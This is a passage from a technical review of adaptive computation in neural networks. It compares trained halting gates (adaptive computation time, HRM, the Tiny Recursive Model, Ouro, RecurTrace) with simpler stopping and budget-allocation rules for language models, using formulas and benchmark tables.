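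An unsolvable problem is the counterpart of contingency degradation. Researchers could leave out a fare that the model needs to compare the tickets, so that no amount of reasoning can settle the question. The problem should still look difficult, because a rule based on difficulty or low confidence will then keep the model working. The test is more informative when combined with higher stakes. Sripada describes experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people planned more carefully when more money was at stake, but not when planning didn't improve their accuracy. A simple habit of working harder for larger rewards can't explain this result.

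In the last test, several problems share one budget. Suppose a model has 2,000 tokens for two problems. The first thousand tokens on problem A add 0.20 to the expected score, and the second thousand add 0.05. If a thousand tokens on problem B would add 0.10, the model should divide the budget equally. If they would add only 0.02, it should spend all 2,000 on A. The right amount for A therefore depends on B, even when A stays the same.

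| Change | Explicit metareasoning | Learned value comparison | Learned stopping policy | Single-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | Stops sooner | Stops sooner if it subtracts the price separately or trained with varying prices | Stops sooner only if it trained with varying prices | No change |
| Higher stakes | Continues longer where computation helps | Continues longer if it scales the predicted gain or trained with varying stakes | Continues longer only if it trained with varying stakes | No change |
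| Hopeless problem | Stops early if its predictions are accurate | Stops early if it learned to recognize such problems | Stops early if it learned to recognize such problems | Continues to the limit if the cue is difficulty or low confidence |
| Shared budget | Spending on one problem depends on the others | Can rank the problems by predicted gain | Treats each problem alone unless it trained with shared budgets | Treats each problem alone |

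Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In the ticket example, raising the price from 0.05 to 0.15 should not change even a value-estimating model's behavior, because the gain of 0.20 still exceeds the price. Researchers therefore have to move the price past the switching point and check that the model has registered the change. Turner and Balleine (2023) add in *Stimulus control of habits* that psychologists have no equally well-established test that positively identifies a habit, so they often infer one from a failure to respond to devaluation.

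Passing is also ambiguous, because a policy trained with the penalty for computing and the stakes as inputs can respond correctly to both without comparing anything. Akam and colleagues showed this problem in simulations of a widely used test for planning. In their simplified version, action A leads to state *a* 80 percent of the time, and action B leads to state *b* equally often. One state gives rewards much more often than the other, and occasionally the two states swap reward rates. A planner works out which state is currently better and chooses the action that usually leads there. But an agent can also learn fixed rules, such as choosing A after a reward in state *a*, and the standard analyses then classify it as a planner.

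*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* blocked this shortcut by occasionally reversing which action usually led to which state. For a network, the equivalent is to change a relation that stayed fixed throughout training. For example, researchers could tell a model that a checking tool it has always relied on now returns random results, and see whether it stops using the tool. A learned mapping is less likely to pass this test, but training on enough variations could cover this case too. To rule out such a mapping, researchers have to alter the benefit and cost variables inside the network.

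## What do trained halting gates compute?

A halting gate is usually a single layer that turns a network's internal state into one or two numbers. Its designers publish the targets they trained those numbers to match and the rule that converts them into a decision, so much of what a gate computes is known without probing. Designs since 2016 differ mainly in when they weigh the benefit of further computation against the resources it requires. Some do this during training, some at run time, and some not at all.

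### A price in the loss

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a recurrent network control how many times it updates its internal state. After each update, a halting unit converts the state into a number between 0 and 1. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99, and its answer is an average of the outputs from all steps, weighted by the halting numbers.

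Without a limit, such a network tends to compute for as long as it can. Graves therefore added a time cost to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The cost is a price $\tau$ multiplied by roughly the number of updates. If $N$ is the last step, the gradient of the loss for the halting number $h^n$ of an earlier step is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\mathcal L}}{\partial h^n}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial y}\,(y^n-y^N)+\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s}\,(s^n-s^N)-\tau$$

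where $y^n$ and $s^n$ are the output and state after step $n$. The first two terms estimate how much the error would grow if the network relied more on step $n$ and less on the last step. Training raises the halting number if that growth is smaller than $\tau$ and lowers it if the growth is larger. Every training update thus compares a benefit with a price. At run time only the halting unit remains, and it outputs neither of them.

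Graves tested the method on parity, where the network receives 64 numbers at once and must report whether the count of ones is odd. Networks without the halting unit were wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Networks with the unit had an average error below 5 percent when the penalty on computation time was 0.03 or less. The results depended heavily on the penalty, though, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose it.

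The halting numbers also need not indicate when to stop. In a variant that penalized the expected number of steps, networks kept the penalty low by putting nearly all the stopping probability on the first step, but they went on computing. They made their final outputs so large that these dominated the weighted average of outputs despite their small probabilities.

### Two values or one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 2025 network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles such as Sudoku, has a gate that compares values directly. The network works in rounds, up to 16 of them, and produces a complete answer after each. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe the gate. It reads the state of the network's slower, high-level module and outputs two estimates, $Q_{\text{halt}}$ and $Q_{\text{go}}$. Their training targets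 after round $m$ are

$$G_{\text{halt}}^{(m)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}\qquad G_{\text{go}}^{(m)}=\max\big(Q_{\text{halt}}^{(m+1)},\,Q_{\text{go}}^{(m+1)}\big)$$

The gate compares two learned values, $Q_{\text{halt}}$ for halting and $Q_{\text{go}}$ for continuing. The training target for $Q_{\text{go}}$ is the larger of the gate's own two estimates one round later, except at the round limit, where it is the later estimate for halting. The network stops when $Q_{\text{halt}}$ exceeds $Q_{\text{go}}$, provided it has completed a minimum number of rounds. Training sometimes raises this minimum at random so that the gate is also trained on the results of later rounds.

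This comparison, however, includes no penalty for further computation. A right answer earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives. If the answer has a 60 percent chance of being right now, the network should continue even if another round would raise that chance only to 61 percent. Stopping is strictly better only when further rounds are likely to make the answer worse. On a solved puzzle, the values of stopping and continuing are both close to 1, so small errors in the estimates determine whether the network stops.

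That makes it less surprising that the second value proved unnecessary. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces a smaller successor to HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model, whose gate has a single output. The gate is trained to predict whether the current answer is correct, and the training loop stops work on a puzzle when the estimated probability exceeds one half. In the terms used here, this is a single-cue rule with learned confidence as the cue. It also reduces the compute needed for training, because HRM needs an extra pass of the whole network to obtain the target for continuing.

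On Sudoku-Extreme, with 1,000 training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles, the model solved 87.4 percent of the test puzzles with the single output and 86.1 percent with both. Jolicoeur-Martineau treats the difference as insignificant. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for GRAM, a related model that adds random variation to its rounds so that it can explore several routes to an answer. They describe a gate with both values but found, without giving figures, that the halting value alone "performs comparably". Their released code uses only the halting value.

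Like HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model halts early only during training and runs all 16 rounds at test time. The 87.4 and 86.1 percent accuracies were therefore measured at full depth, without early halting. GRAM can halt at run time, but the inference procedure that Baek and colleagues publish switches halting off to keep comparisons fair.

In these models, the gate schedules training. Once the network has solved a puzzle, it moves on to another, and HRM used fewer than two rounds per puzzle on average when training on Sudoku. Accuracy dropped significantly when Jolicoeur-Martineau removed early stopping, probably because the network then spent too long on the same examples. So the ablation shows that an estimate of correctness can schedule training about as well as a comparison of values, but not which of the two would budget computation better on a new puzzle.

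### Benefit in the label

Ouro is a family of language models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters that pass each token through the same layers up to four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, gave it a gate that reads the internal state after each loop and outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of exiting there. The model exits when the accumulated probability

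$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-\lambda_j)$$

reaches a threshold. For example, if the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the accumulated probabilities are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.685. A threshold of 0.3 then gives two loops and a threshold of 0.5 gives three, so users can buy more computation without retraining.

In the first of two training stages, the gate and the language model learn together, and the exit probabilities determine how much the error after each loop counts. Without a correction, every token ends up using all four loops, because deeper loops predict better, so they gain probability, receive more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues counteract this with a term that rewards spreading the exit probability over the loops.

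In the second stage they freeze the language model and train only the gate, using the measured benefit of looping. If $L_t$ is the loss on a token after loop $t$, the improvement and the label for continuing are

$$I_t=\max(0,\;L_{t-1}-L_t)\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(I_t-0.005)}}$$

The 0.005 sets how much improvement justifies another loop. An improvement of that size gives a label of 0.5, and an improvement of 0.05 gives 0.90. Calculating the label requires the correct next token, which the model doesn't have when it runs. So the training target compares the marginal benefit with this threshold, while at run time one linear layer produces one probability in one pass.

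The published formula has two odd features. It pairs the gate's output after loop $t$ with the gain from loop $t$ rather than the gain from the next loop. The gate therefore learns whether the latest loop helped, which is a good guide to the next loop only if gains shrink steadily. (Lin and colleagues' planner relied on a similar assumption.) The formula also counts any worsening as zero improvement, so the label never falls below 0.44, and the target exit probability is only 0.56 even after a useless loop.

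On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored about 66 percent at an average of 2.5 loops when its gate was trained in both stages, and 64 percent when the gate was trained only in the first. The second stage raised accuracy at every budget. But an untrained rule that exits when the internal state has changed little since the previous loop scored within one or two points of the fully trained gate at averages of two to three loops.

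The labels in RecurTrace look further ahead. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, take an existing Qwen3 model, repeat three of its middle layers, and let each loop consult the states of earlier ones. After each loop, a halting head reads the pooled state of the prompt and outputs a probability that continuing will help. Its label is

$$y_t=1\quad\text{if}\quad \min_{t'>t}L_{t'}<L_t-\delta$$

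and 0 otherwise, where $\delta$ is a small margin. This label still says "continue" when the next loop achieves nothing by itself but two loops together reduce the loss. On the other hand, it ignores how long the gain takes to arrive, so an improvement at the eighth loop counts as much as one at the third. A form of price comes in afterwards, when the researchers choose the stopping threshold on separate data as the one with the fewest loops that doesn't make predictions worse.

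Wang and colleagues compared stopping rules on 2,400 questions from MathQA, a mathematics test, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The results below are averages over three training runs.

| Stopping rule | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 54.7% |
| Always eight loops | 8.00 | 53.6% |
| Always sixteen loops | 16.00 | 47.5% |
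| Adaptive computation time | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Exit when the leading answer has a large margin (CALM) | 5.63 | 54.1% |
| Learned confidence (LoopUS) | 3.21 | 55.3% |
| Continue where the prediction is wrong (Think-at-Hard) | 2.12 | 55.7% |
| RecurTrace | 2.04 | 56.9% |

On MathQA, RecurTrace beat two fixed loops by 2.2 points, or 53 of 2,400 questions, with almost the same computation. It used only about 96 more loops in total. Much of its advantage over a single loop comes from the designers' rule that every question gets at least two loops. Without this minimum, the halting head mostly stops after one. The researchers chose MathQA because it left the most room for adaptive depth, so other tasks may offer less.

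| Design | What the gate reads | Training target | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time | State after each update | Low error plus a fixed price per update | Halting numbers add up to 0.99 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | High-level state after each round | Whether the answer is right, and the better of the next round's estimates | Value of halting exceeds value of continuing |
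| Tiny Recursive Model | Internal form of the current answer | Whether the answer is right | Probability passes 0.5 (in training only) |
| Ouro | State of a token after each loop | Whether the latest loop reduced the loss by more than 0.005 | Accumulated exit probability reaches a chosen threshold |
| RecurTrace | Pooled state of the prompt after each loop | Whether any deeper loop would reduce the loss | Probability of benefit falls below a chosen threshold, after at least two loops |

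### Gates that collapse

A gate can compute a different number for every input and still stop at the same depth on almost all of them. Researchers have seen this at both the maximum and minimum depth. Without the extra term, Ouro's first-stage training drifts to the last loop. In the MathQA comparison, adaptive computation time and its successor PonderNet, which pulls the gate towards a preset distribution of stopping times, both collapsed to a single loop. When given the same two-loop minimum as RecurTrace, they always stopped at two loops.

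Adaptive computation time had worked well on parity, and the difference in results probably comes from the networks. Graves's parity network performed very poorly without extra steps, so their benefit far outweighed the penalty for taking them. Qwen3 had already learned to answer after a single pass, and few questions gained from more loops, so the constant pressure to stop early easily outweighed the benefit of continuing.

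The released Ouro models show a milder collapse, at a middle depth. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens exited after each loop across many tests. Nearly all exited after the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and practically none after the first. Most tokens exited at the same depth as the token before them. With a threshold of 0.3, about 80 percent of the tokens generated by the reasoning-trained versions exited after two loops.

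They blame the term that spreads exit probability over the loops, because training applies it to every token separately. In the extreme case, the gate would give each of the four loops the same probability for every token, so the accumulated probabilities would always be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. A threshold of 0.3 would then stop every token after the second loop, and a threshold of 0.6 after the third, regardless of difficulty.

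Mishra and colleagues propose a training term that spreads exits over the whole batch while leaving each token free to exit decisively at one depth. They trained 160-million-parameter models with and without this term on 20 billion tokens. With it, exit depth varied widely between neighbouring tokens, and in a few samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. But when the pressure to spread exits was strong from the start of training, the model did all its useful work in the first loop. The method remains untested in larger models.

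### Savings on paper

Ouro's released code saves no computation, however early its gate fires. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, and Mishra and colleagues both point out that it runs all four loops on every token and then picks which loop's result to use. It runs them all because a language model processes each token using stored data about earlier ones, and Ouro keeps a separate store for each loop. If a token exited after two loops, the stores for the third and fourth would have no data about it when a later token reached those loops.

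This explains an apparent conflict with *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), which reports that the gate makes Ouro 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast. These speedups almost exactly equal four divided by the average number of loops, so they apply to an implementation that actually stops looping early.

In Mishra and colleagues' version, when a later token needs data from a loop that an earlier token never ran, it gets the data from the deepest loop that the earlier token completed. This works on the existing models without retraining and cuts computation by up to 30 percent while keeping full-depth performance. The table shows average scores for the smaller Ouro model, with early exits in both the prompt and the answer. The average depths cover all the tests together.

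| Rule | Average loops | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 35.8% | 62.9% |
| Gate, threshold 0.3 | 2.63 | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Always three loops | 3.00 | 60.5% | 67.8% |
| Gate, threshold 0.5 | 3.21 | 62.4% | 67.7% |
| Always four loops | 4.00 | 64.2% | 67.9% |

Linear interpolation between the fixed-depth scores would give about 51 percent on written answers at an average of 2.63 loops, and the gate reaches 58 percent. So the variation in its exits, though small, improves accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, a fixed three loops does as well as the gate, which averages 3.21.

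On MMLU alone, the model scored 61.9 percent at the lower threshold and 66.2 percent at the higher one. Zhu and colleagues reported about 66 percent at 2.5 loops. The set-ups differ, but part of the gap may arise because the released code lets a token that exits early draw on earlier tokens that have been through every loop.

### Good gates need good intermediate states

In adaptive computation time, PonderNet and the first stage of Ouro's training, the gate also determines how much each loop's error counts, so it shapes the states it reads. Popescu and colleagues separated halting from this weighting in small looped networks that solve arithmetic problems of up to ten operations in at most six loops. They trained some networks together with a gate. For the others, they gave each loop's error a fixed weight, trained without a gate, and afterwards added a rule that stops the network when its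 leading answer is far enough ahead of the next.

The simple rule did much better than either gate. With weights that favoured early loops, the network reached 95 percent accuracy at an average of 1.4 loops and 99 percent at about 1.6. Comparable networks trained with a linear gate needed 2.8 loops for 95 percent and never reached 98. A larger gate did worse, needing 3.6 loops.

The learned gates tracked difficulty, assigning later exits to problems with more operations, but the answers available at those exits were poor. In one representative pair, the network trained with a gate solved 76 percent of the problems even with all six loops, while the network trained without one solved all of them.

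To find the cause, the researchers froze both kinds of network and trained new gates on them. The new gates stopped early with little loss of accuracy on the network with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on the network that had been trained together with a gate. So a simple gate can read a good stopping signal if training has put one in the network's state.

In the same experiment, new gates trained to minimize expected error did better than gates trained on labels like those in Ouro's second stage. The gates trained on labels stopped later for no gain, possibly because extra loops keep raising the probability of an answer that is already right. The labels count this as a benefit, although the answer stays the same.

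RecurTrace's results seem to conflict with this, because rules based on confidence wasted loops and labels based on benefit did best. Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. In the arithmetic network with fixed weights, every problem is solvable and further loops do little harm, so high confidence nearly always means the work is done. On MathQA, accuracy peaks at two loops and then falls. A model that waits until it is confident may loop past its best answer, or keep looping on a question it will never get right.

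### When adaptive halting wins

Popescu and colleagues also compared Ouro's own gate with simple rules based on confidence or on how much the state had changed, using two models and six tests. For each of the 12 combinations of model and test, they chose the best simple rule on separate data. That rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. In three others, the gate was at least as accurate and used fewer loops. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained gate was best at every budget, but they tested only one benchmark and one simple rule, so the two findings don't conflict.

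Pagadala showed that such rankings also depend on how researchers choose the thresholds. His trained probe uses nine simple features, such as confidence and the gate's own output, to predict whether the model's current answer will stay the same through all later loops. This target doesn't distinguish changes that correct the answer from changes that make it wrong.

He allowed each method to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy relative to four loops. When only the estimated loss on development data had to stay within that limit, Ouro's gate saved 35.9 percent of the loops on new questions and the probe saved 33.7 percent, but most of the thresholds chosen this way led to a larger loss than allowed on those questions. When the upper end of the uncertainty range also had to stay within the limit, the gate saved 18.6 percent and the probe 23.9 percent. The table shows the savings under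 this stricter requirement. All the savings are calculated from complete four-loop runs, with one stopping decision per question.

| Test | Best fixed depth | Ouro's gate | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0% | 16.1% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 26.2% | 27.9% |

On HellaSwag, three loops are enough for nearly every question, so a fixed depth gives almost all the savings. On the other two tests, many questions didn't need the fourth loop, but dropping it for every question failed the accuracy requirement. Adaptive halting helps when questions differ in how much they gain from another loop and those differences can be predicted from the state.

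The probe had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained rule that stops when the answer probabilities have barely changed since the previous loop. The difference in savings was 0.1 percentage points (uncertainty range −0.4 to 0.7). On Social IQa, a test it had not trained on, the probe stopped too early and lost 3.3 points of accuracy, while Ouro's gate stayed within the limit.

### Is a comparison at run time necessary?

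Among these designs, only HRM's original gate and GRAM's two-value version compare values at run time. The experiments that dropped the second value give little reason to think the comparison is necessary, but they measured accuracy without penalizing computation, so the comparison had little use. If each round carried a penalty, the gate would have to distinguish between answers that are equally likely to be correct but differ in how much more computation would improve them. Ehab and colleagues proved that an estimate of correctness can't do this.

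RecurTrace's head, however, makes that distinction with one output and no second value, because its labels record whether deeper loops helped. It was the best rule at about two loops. Like Ehab and colleagues' stopping head for written reasoning, it relies on training to compare outcomes.

These gates are amortized, so they have the limits of amortized rules. Ouro's labels include a single fixed penalty per loop, 0.005, and RecurTrace's include none. Users can move the stopping threshold after training, but none of these experiments tested whether the gate's exits match the best policy when the loop penalty or the reward for a right answer is raised.

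## Do predictors of benefit outperform simpler budget rules for language models?

A halting gate controls computation for one input at a time, but a company running a language model often has to divide limited computation among many waiting questions. It can compare predictions of how much each question would gain from further work, or follow a simpler rule, such as one token limit for every question. Several experiments have compared these approaches.

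### Predicting the gain from another sample

Much of this work goes back to a 2024 system by Damani and colleagues that generates several answers to a question and keeps the best one. Its unit of computation is one sampled answer. Before the language model writes anything, a module predicts how much each additional answer would help. For programming and chat, the module is a two-layer network whose input is the language model's last hidden state after processing the question. For mathematics, it is a lightly fine-tuned version of the language model.

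To train the module, the researchers generated 128 answers to each mathematics question, graded them, and taught the module to predict the share that were right. The marginal-gain formula for repeated attempts then converts this prediction into the gain from each further sample. At run time, making the prediction takes far less computation than generating an answer.

Damani and colleagues turned these predictions into budgets in two ways. The online version takes a batch of questions and assigns samples one at a time to the question with the largest predicted gain until the budget runs out. If the predictions are right, no other division does better. The offline version sorts held-out questions into bins by their predicted chance of success, calculates the best budget for each bin in advance, and stores the results in a table. A new question gets the budget for its bin, regardless of the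 other questions. Both versions can use the same predictor, but the online version is a learned value comparison, while the table is a single-cue rule with several thresholds.

On programming problems, where the system could test every program, both versions clearly beat equal shares when the budget was below eight samples per problem. With larger budgets, the table still beat equal shares, but the online version did worse than equal shares. On mathematics, the two versions performed almost identically. With eight or more samples per problem, they matched the accuracy of equal shares while using 25 to 50 percent less computation.

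The predictor was somewhat less accurate on programming, where it placed 74 percent of problems in the correct half by difficulty, compared with 84 percent in mathematics. But Damani and colleagues attribute the online version's failure mainly to hopeless problems, which made up half of the programming set but only 5 percent of the mathematics set.

### Why errors matter more with a large budget

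For example, suppose a model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and can never solve another, but the predictor gives the second a 1 percent chance. With eight samples to divide, the online method gives all eight to the solvable problem, because even the eighth has a predicted gain of 0.042, compared with 0.01 for a first sample on the other problem. The model then solves the solvable problem with probability 0.83, compared with 0.59 if the samples were split equally.

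With 64 samples, the same method does worse than equal shares. After 14 samples, the predicted gain on the solvable problem drops below 0.01, and the hopeless problem looks like the better choice. The hopeless problem ends up with 48 of the 64 samples, and the chance of solving the solvable one is 0.97, compared with 0.999 under equal shares.

The prediction error is the same in both cases, but the gain from the last sample the budget allows is much smaller in the second. That gain acts as a cutoff. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that in the best division, every extra sample included gains at least the cutoff and every sample left out gains at most the cutoff. In the example, the cutoff falls from 0.042 to 0.006 as the budget grows. An error of 0.01 is harmless at the higher cutoff but determines most of the allocation at the lower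 one.

Such errors affect the table less because every problem in a bin gets the same budget. Hopeless problems share a bin with problems that the model occasionally solves, so overestimating one problem can't give it a large share of the samples.

### When reallocation pays

Moving samples between questions helps only if some questions benefit more than others from extra samples. On ordinary chat questions, Damani and colleagues' predictor saved at most 10 percent of the samples, and perfect predictions would have saved only 15 to 25 percent. The savings rose to between 25 and 40 percent on questions selected because their answers varied either very little or very much in quality.

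A similar pattern appears outside language models. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) studied three neural networks that plan round trips through many destinations by generating many routes and keeping the shortest. On problems like those in training, the best possible division of samples among problems would reduce the networks' total gap to near-optimal routes by at most 2.5 percent. When half of the problems had clustered destinations, which the networks had not trained on, the possible reduction rose to 12 or 13 percent for two of the networks. The spread of difficulty within a set of problems predicted the gain, but the effect of average difficulty changed direction between experiments.

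Bae also compared two ways of dividing the budget after 20 trial routes per problem. One fitted a curve to the trial results and used it to predict the gain from each further route. The other gave more samples to problems whose best trial route was far shorter than the typical one. On the two networks that performed poorly on clusters, the fitted curves achieved 88 and 93 percent of the possible gain, and the simpler rule achieved 62 and 66 percent. The third network performed well on clusters, so even a perfect division would have gained only 0.5 percent. There the fitted curves did 1.35 percent worse than equal shares because they extrapolated small differences that were not real, while the simpler rule did 0.16 percent worse.

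In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae measured how accurate the predictions need to be for language models. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters was given an average of 16 attempts per competition mathematics problem, and a checker confirmed right answers. Trying the unsolved problems in turn solved 14 percent of the problems, while favouring those on which a related model had often succeeded solved 27 percent.

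Bae then added noise to the related model's success rates. The advantage over taking turns was 12.2 points when the noisy rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true ones. It fell to 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.67 and to 0.6 points at 0.42, and became a loss of 0.8 points at 0.29. Predictions based on the wording of hard problems, including difficulty ratings by much stronger models, mostly had correlations below 0.5, which is too low to help much on problems like these.

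Even fairly accurate predictions can hurt when most problems are easy. A small Qwen model solved 91 percent of one problem set when it cycled through the unsolved problems. A larger model's success rates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the small model's, but using them to allocate attempts reduced the share solved by 4.2 points, and by 10.9 points under another selection rule. The remaining gains lay in a few hard problems, and errors in the predictions kept attempts from going to them. Blending each problem's estimate with the overall distribution of success rates removed the loss at that budget. Like the bins of Damani and colleagues, blending limits the influence of any single extreme estimate.

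### Two samples and a simple rule

A system can also learn about a question by sampling a few answers and checking whether they agree. Nguyen's method draws two answers to every question. If they agree, it draws no more for that question. It divides the remaining samples equally among the questions whose answers disagree, then takes a majority vote on each.

Nguyen derives this rule from the marginal-gain formula. The method estimates each question's chance of success from whether two trial answers agree, then gives each sample to the question with the largest predicted gain. The estimate can only be 1 or about 0.37, so comparing the gains produces the same allocation as the simple rule. A third trial answer would allow a finer ranking, but in an ablation with the smallest model, two trial answers worked better for budgets of up to 12 samples per question.

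The table shows average accuracy on five tests with four samples per question. The confidence threshold stops sampling a question once the leading answer is likely enough to stay ahead, and Nguyen tuned it separately for every model and test to match the budget. PETS, the most explicit method of the group, simulates before each sample how another answer would change its estimates, then chooses the question with the largest expected improvement.

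| Model | Equal shares | Confidence threshold | PETS | Nguyen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 42.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 61.8% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.5% | 66.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 71.6% | 73.5% | 69.3% | 73.1% |

PETS did worse than equal shares on every model. It needs one answer to each question before it can estimate anything, which here takes a quarter of the budget. It matched Nguyen's rule at 16 samples per question, but neither had a clear advantage over equal shares at that budget. The confidence threshold was slightly better than Nguyen's rule on the two largest models and worse on the other three.

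### A learned stopping rule against one token limit

When the budget consists of reasoning tokens, the simplest policy is to cut off reasoning at the same length for every question. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared this policy with a learned rule in 15 combinations of model and task.

The learned rule interrupts the reasoning at up to 14 points and prompts the model for a provisional answer. In one example, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens to work out someone's age. Its provisional answer was 119 after 384 tokens and the correct 109 from 512 tokens onwards, so the second half of the reasoning did not change the answer. At each interruption, a small classifier reads eight features, including the model's confidence, how often the answer has stayed the same and how often words such as "wait" occur. The rule stops the reasoning once the classifier's score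 passes a threshold.

For each policy, the researchers used a statistical test on held-out questions to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that it lost at most 5 percent of all questions. A question counts as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but does not with shortened reasoning. The table shows how many tokens each policy saved compared with full reasoning.

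| Model and task | One token limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, broad academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B, broad academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% |

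The learned rule was better by 10.4 to 17.0 points in the four combinations of Qwen3 models with free-form mathematics. The token limit was better by 4.4 to 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro with all four models, although two of those differences were small compared with their variation across random splits of the data. When Dong and colleagues used the calibration questions to choose between the two policies, average savings rose to 23.7 percent.

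The token limit did well on MMLU-Pro because the models got 18 to 41 percent of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions can't lower accuracy, and the limit shortens all the long attempts at them without having to identify them. On GPQA-Diamond, the models reached some correct answers only after 6,000 tokens or more. A single limit has to be high enough to allow those answers, while the learned rule can stop earlier on other questions.

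The classifier's training target also mattered. Dong and colleagues trained it to predict whether stopping would leave a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected. Stopping therefore counts as safe if the current answer is right or if further reasoning wouldn't help. Compared with training the same classifier to predict only whether the current answer was right, this saved more tokens in 11 of the 15 combinations, fewer in three, and the same number in one. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence, did worse still. Even with a choice of four signals, they saved fewer tokens than the token limit did in 13 combinations. Any one signal is sometimes strong when the answer is wrong, so it needs a strict threshold to meet the 5 percent limit, which means few questions stop early.

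These savings assume that the system can interrupt a model without processing the earlier text again. Through a commercial interface, the user may have to pay to resend everything written so far at each interruption. If a resent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, the token limit does better than the learned rule with 14 interruptions in all 15 combinations. Interrupting less often reduces this expense but leaves fewer chances to stop.

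### A confidence gate before reasoning

A model can also decide once, at the start, whether to reason at all. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) builds a gate for this decision on questions with a fixed list of options, using Qwen models that can answer either directly or after reasoning. The gate takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the options when it answers directly, and adjusts them with labelled examples to match how often the model is right. If the top option is probable enough, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, the model reasons first.

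Qwen3.5-27B got 62.2 percent of 8,359 test questions right when it answered directly and 82.7 percent when it always reasoned. The gate reached 81.6 percent with 81 percent of the reasoning tokens. A version that also ended the reasoning once confidence in the answer was high enough had the same accuracy with 72 percent of the tokens. Ding and colleagues had aimed to use reasoning on at most half of the questions, but the gate used it on 61 to 75 percent across the four models they tested.

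| Type of question | Direct accuracy | Accuracy after reasoning | Share the gate sent to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing dates | 35.5% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Chess puzzles | 40.4% | 45.8% | 97.8% |
| Sorting customer requests (CLINC150) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 9.8% |

The model had low confidence on both date and chess questions, so the gate treated them almost alike, but reasoning nearly always corrected the model's answers about dates and rarely those about chess. Ehab and colleagues' theorem about confidence thresholds implies that better calibration can't solve this problem.

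A different cue, the model's reply when asked whether it could answer the question at a glance, worked better on three of the four models and equally well on the fourth. The researchers used these replies to decide which questions to send to reasoning first. They also trained a classifier on both cues to predict whether the direct answer was right, but it did worse than the at-a-glance cue alone on the three larger models. Ding and colleagues propose training a gate on the gain from reasoning instead. Dong and colleagues' comparison of training targets suggests that this would help, although it involved a different decision.

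### Putting the value of computation into training

Developers can also train a language model to keep its reasoning short. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink, a model trained by reinforcement learning to skip reasoning on easy questions. It used 36 percent fewer tokens than its base model on school mathematics and 56 percent fewer on competition mathematics, without losing accuracy. On the same tasks, the better of the learned rule and the token limit saved 20 and 25 percent of tokens. On MMLU-Pro, however, AdaptThink saved 20 percent while the token limit saved 29 percent, and AdaptThink lost correct answers on 9.5 percent of all questions.

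Rational Metareasoning, the method of De Sabbata and colleagues, builds the value of computation into the training reward and trains the model on the chains of reasoning that score above the average of four for the same question. With its price of 0.1 per token, the score of chain $z_k$ relative to that average is

$$R_k-\bar R=\big[\log\pi(y\mid z_k,x)-0.1\,l(z_k)\big]-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big[\log\pi(y\mid z_j,x)-0.1\,l(z_j)\big]$$

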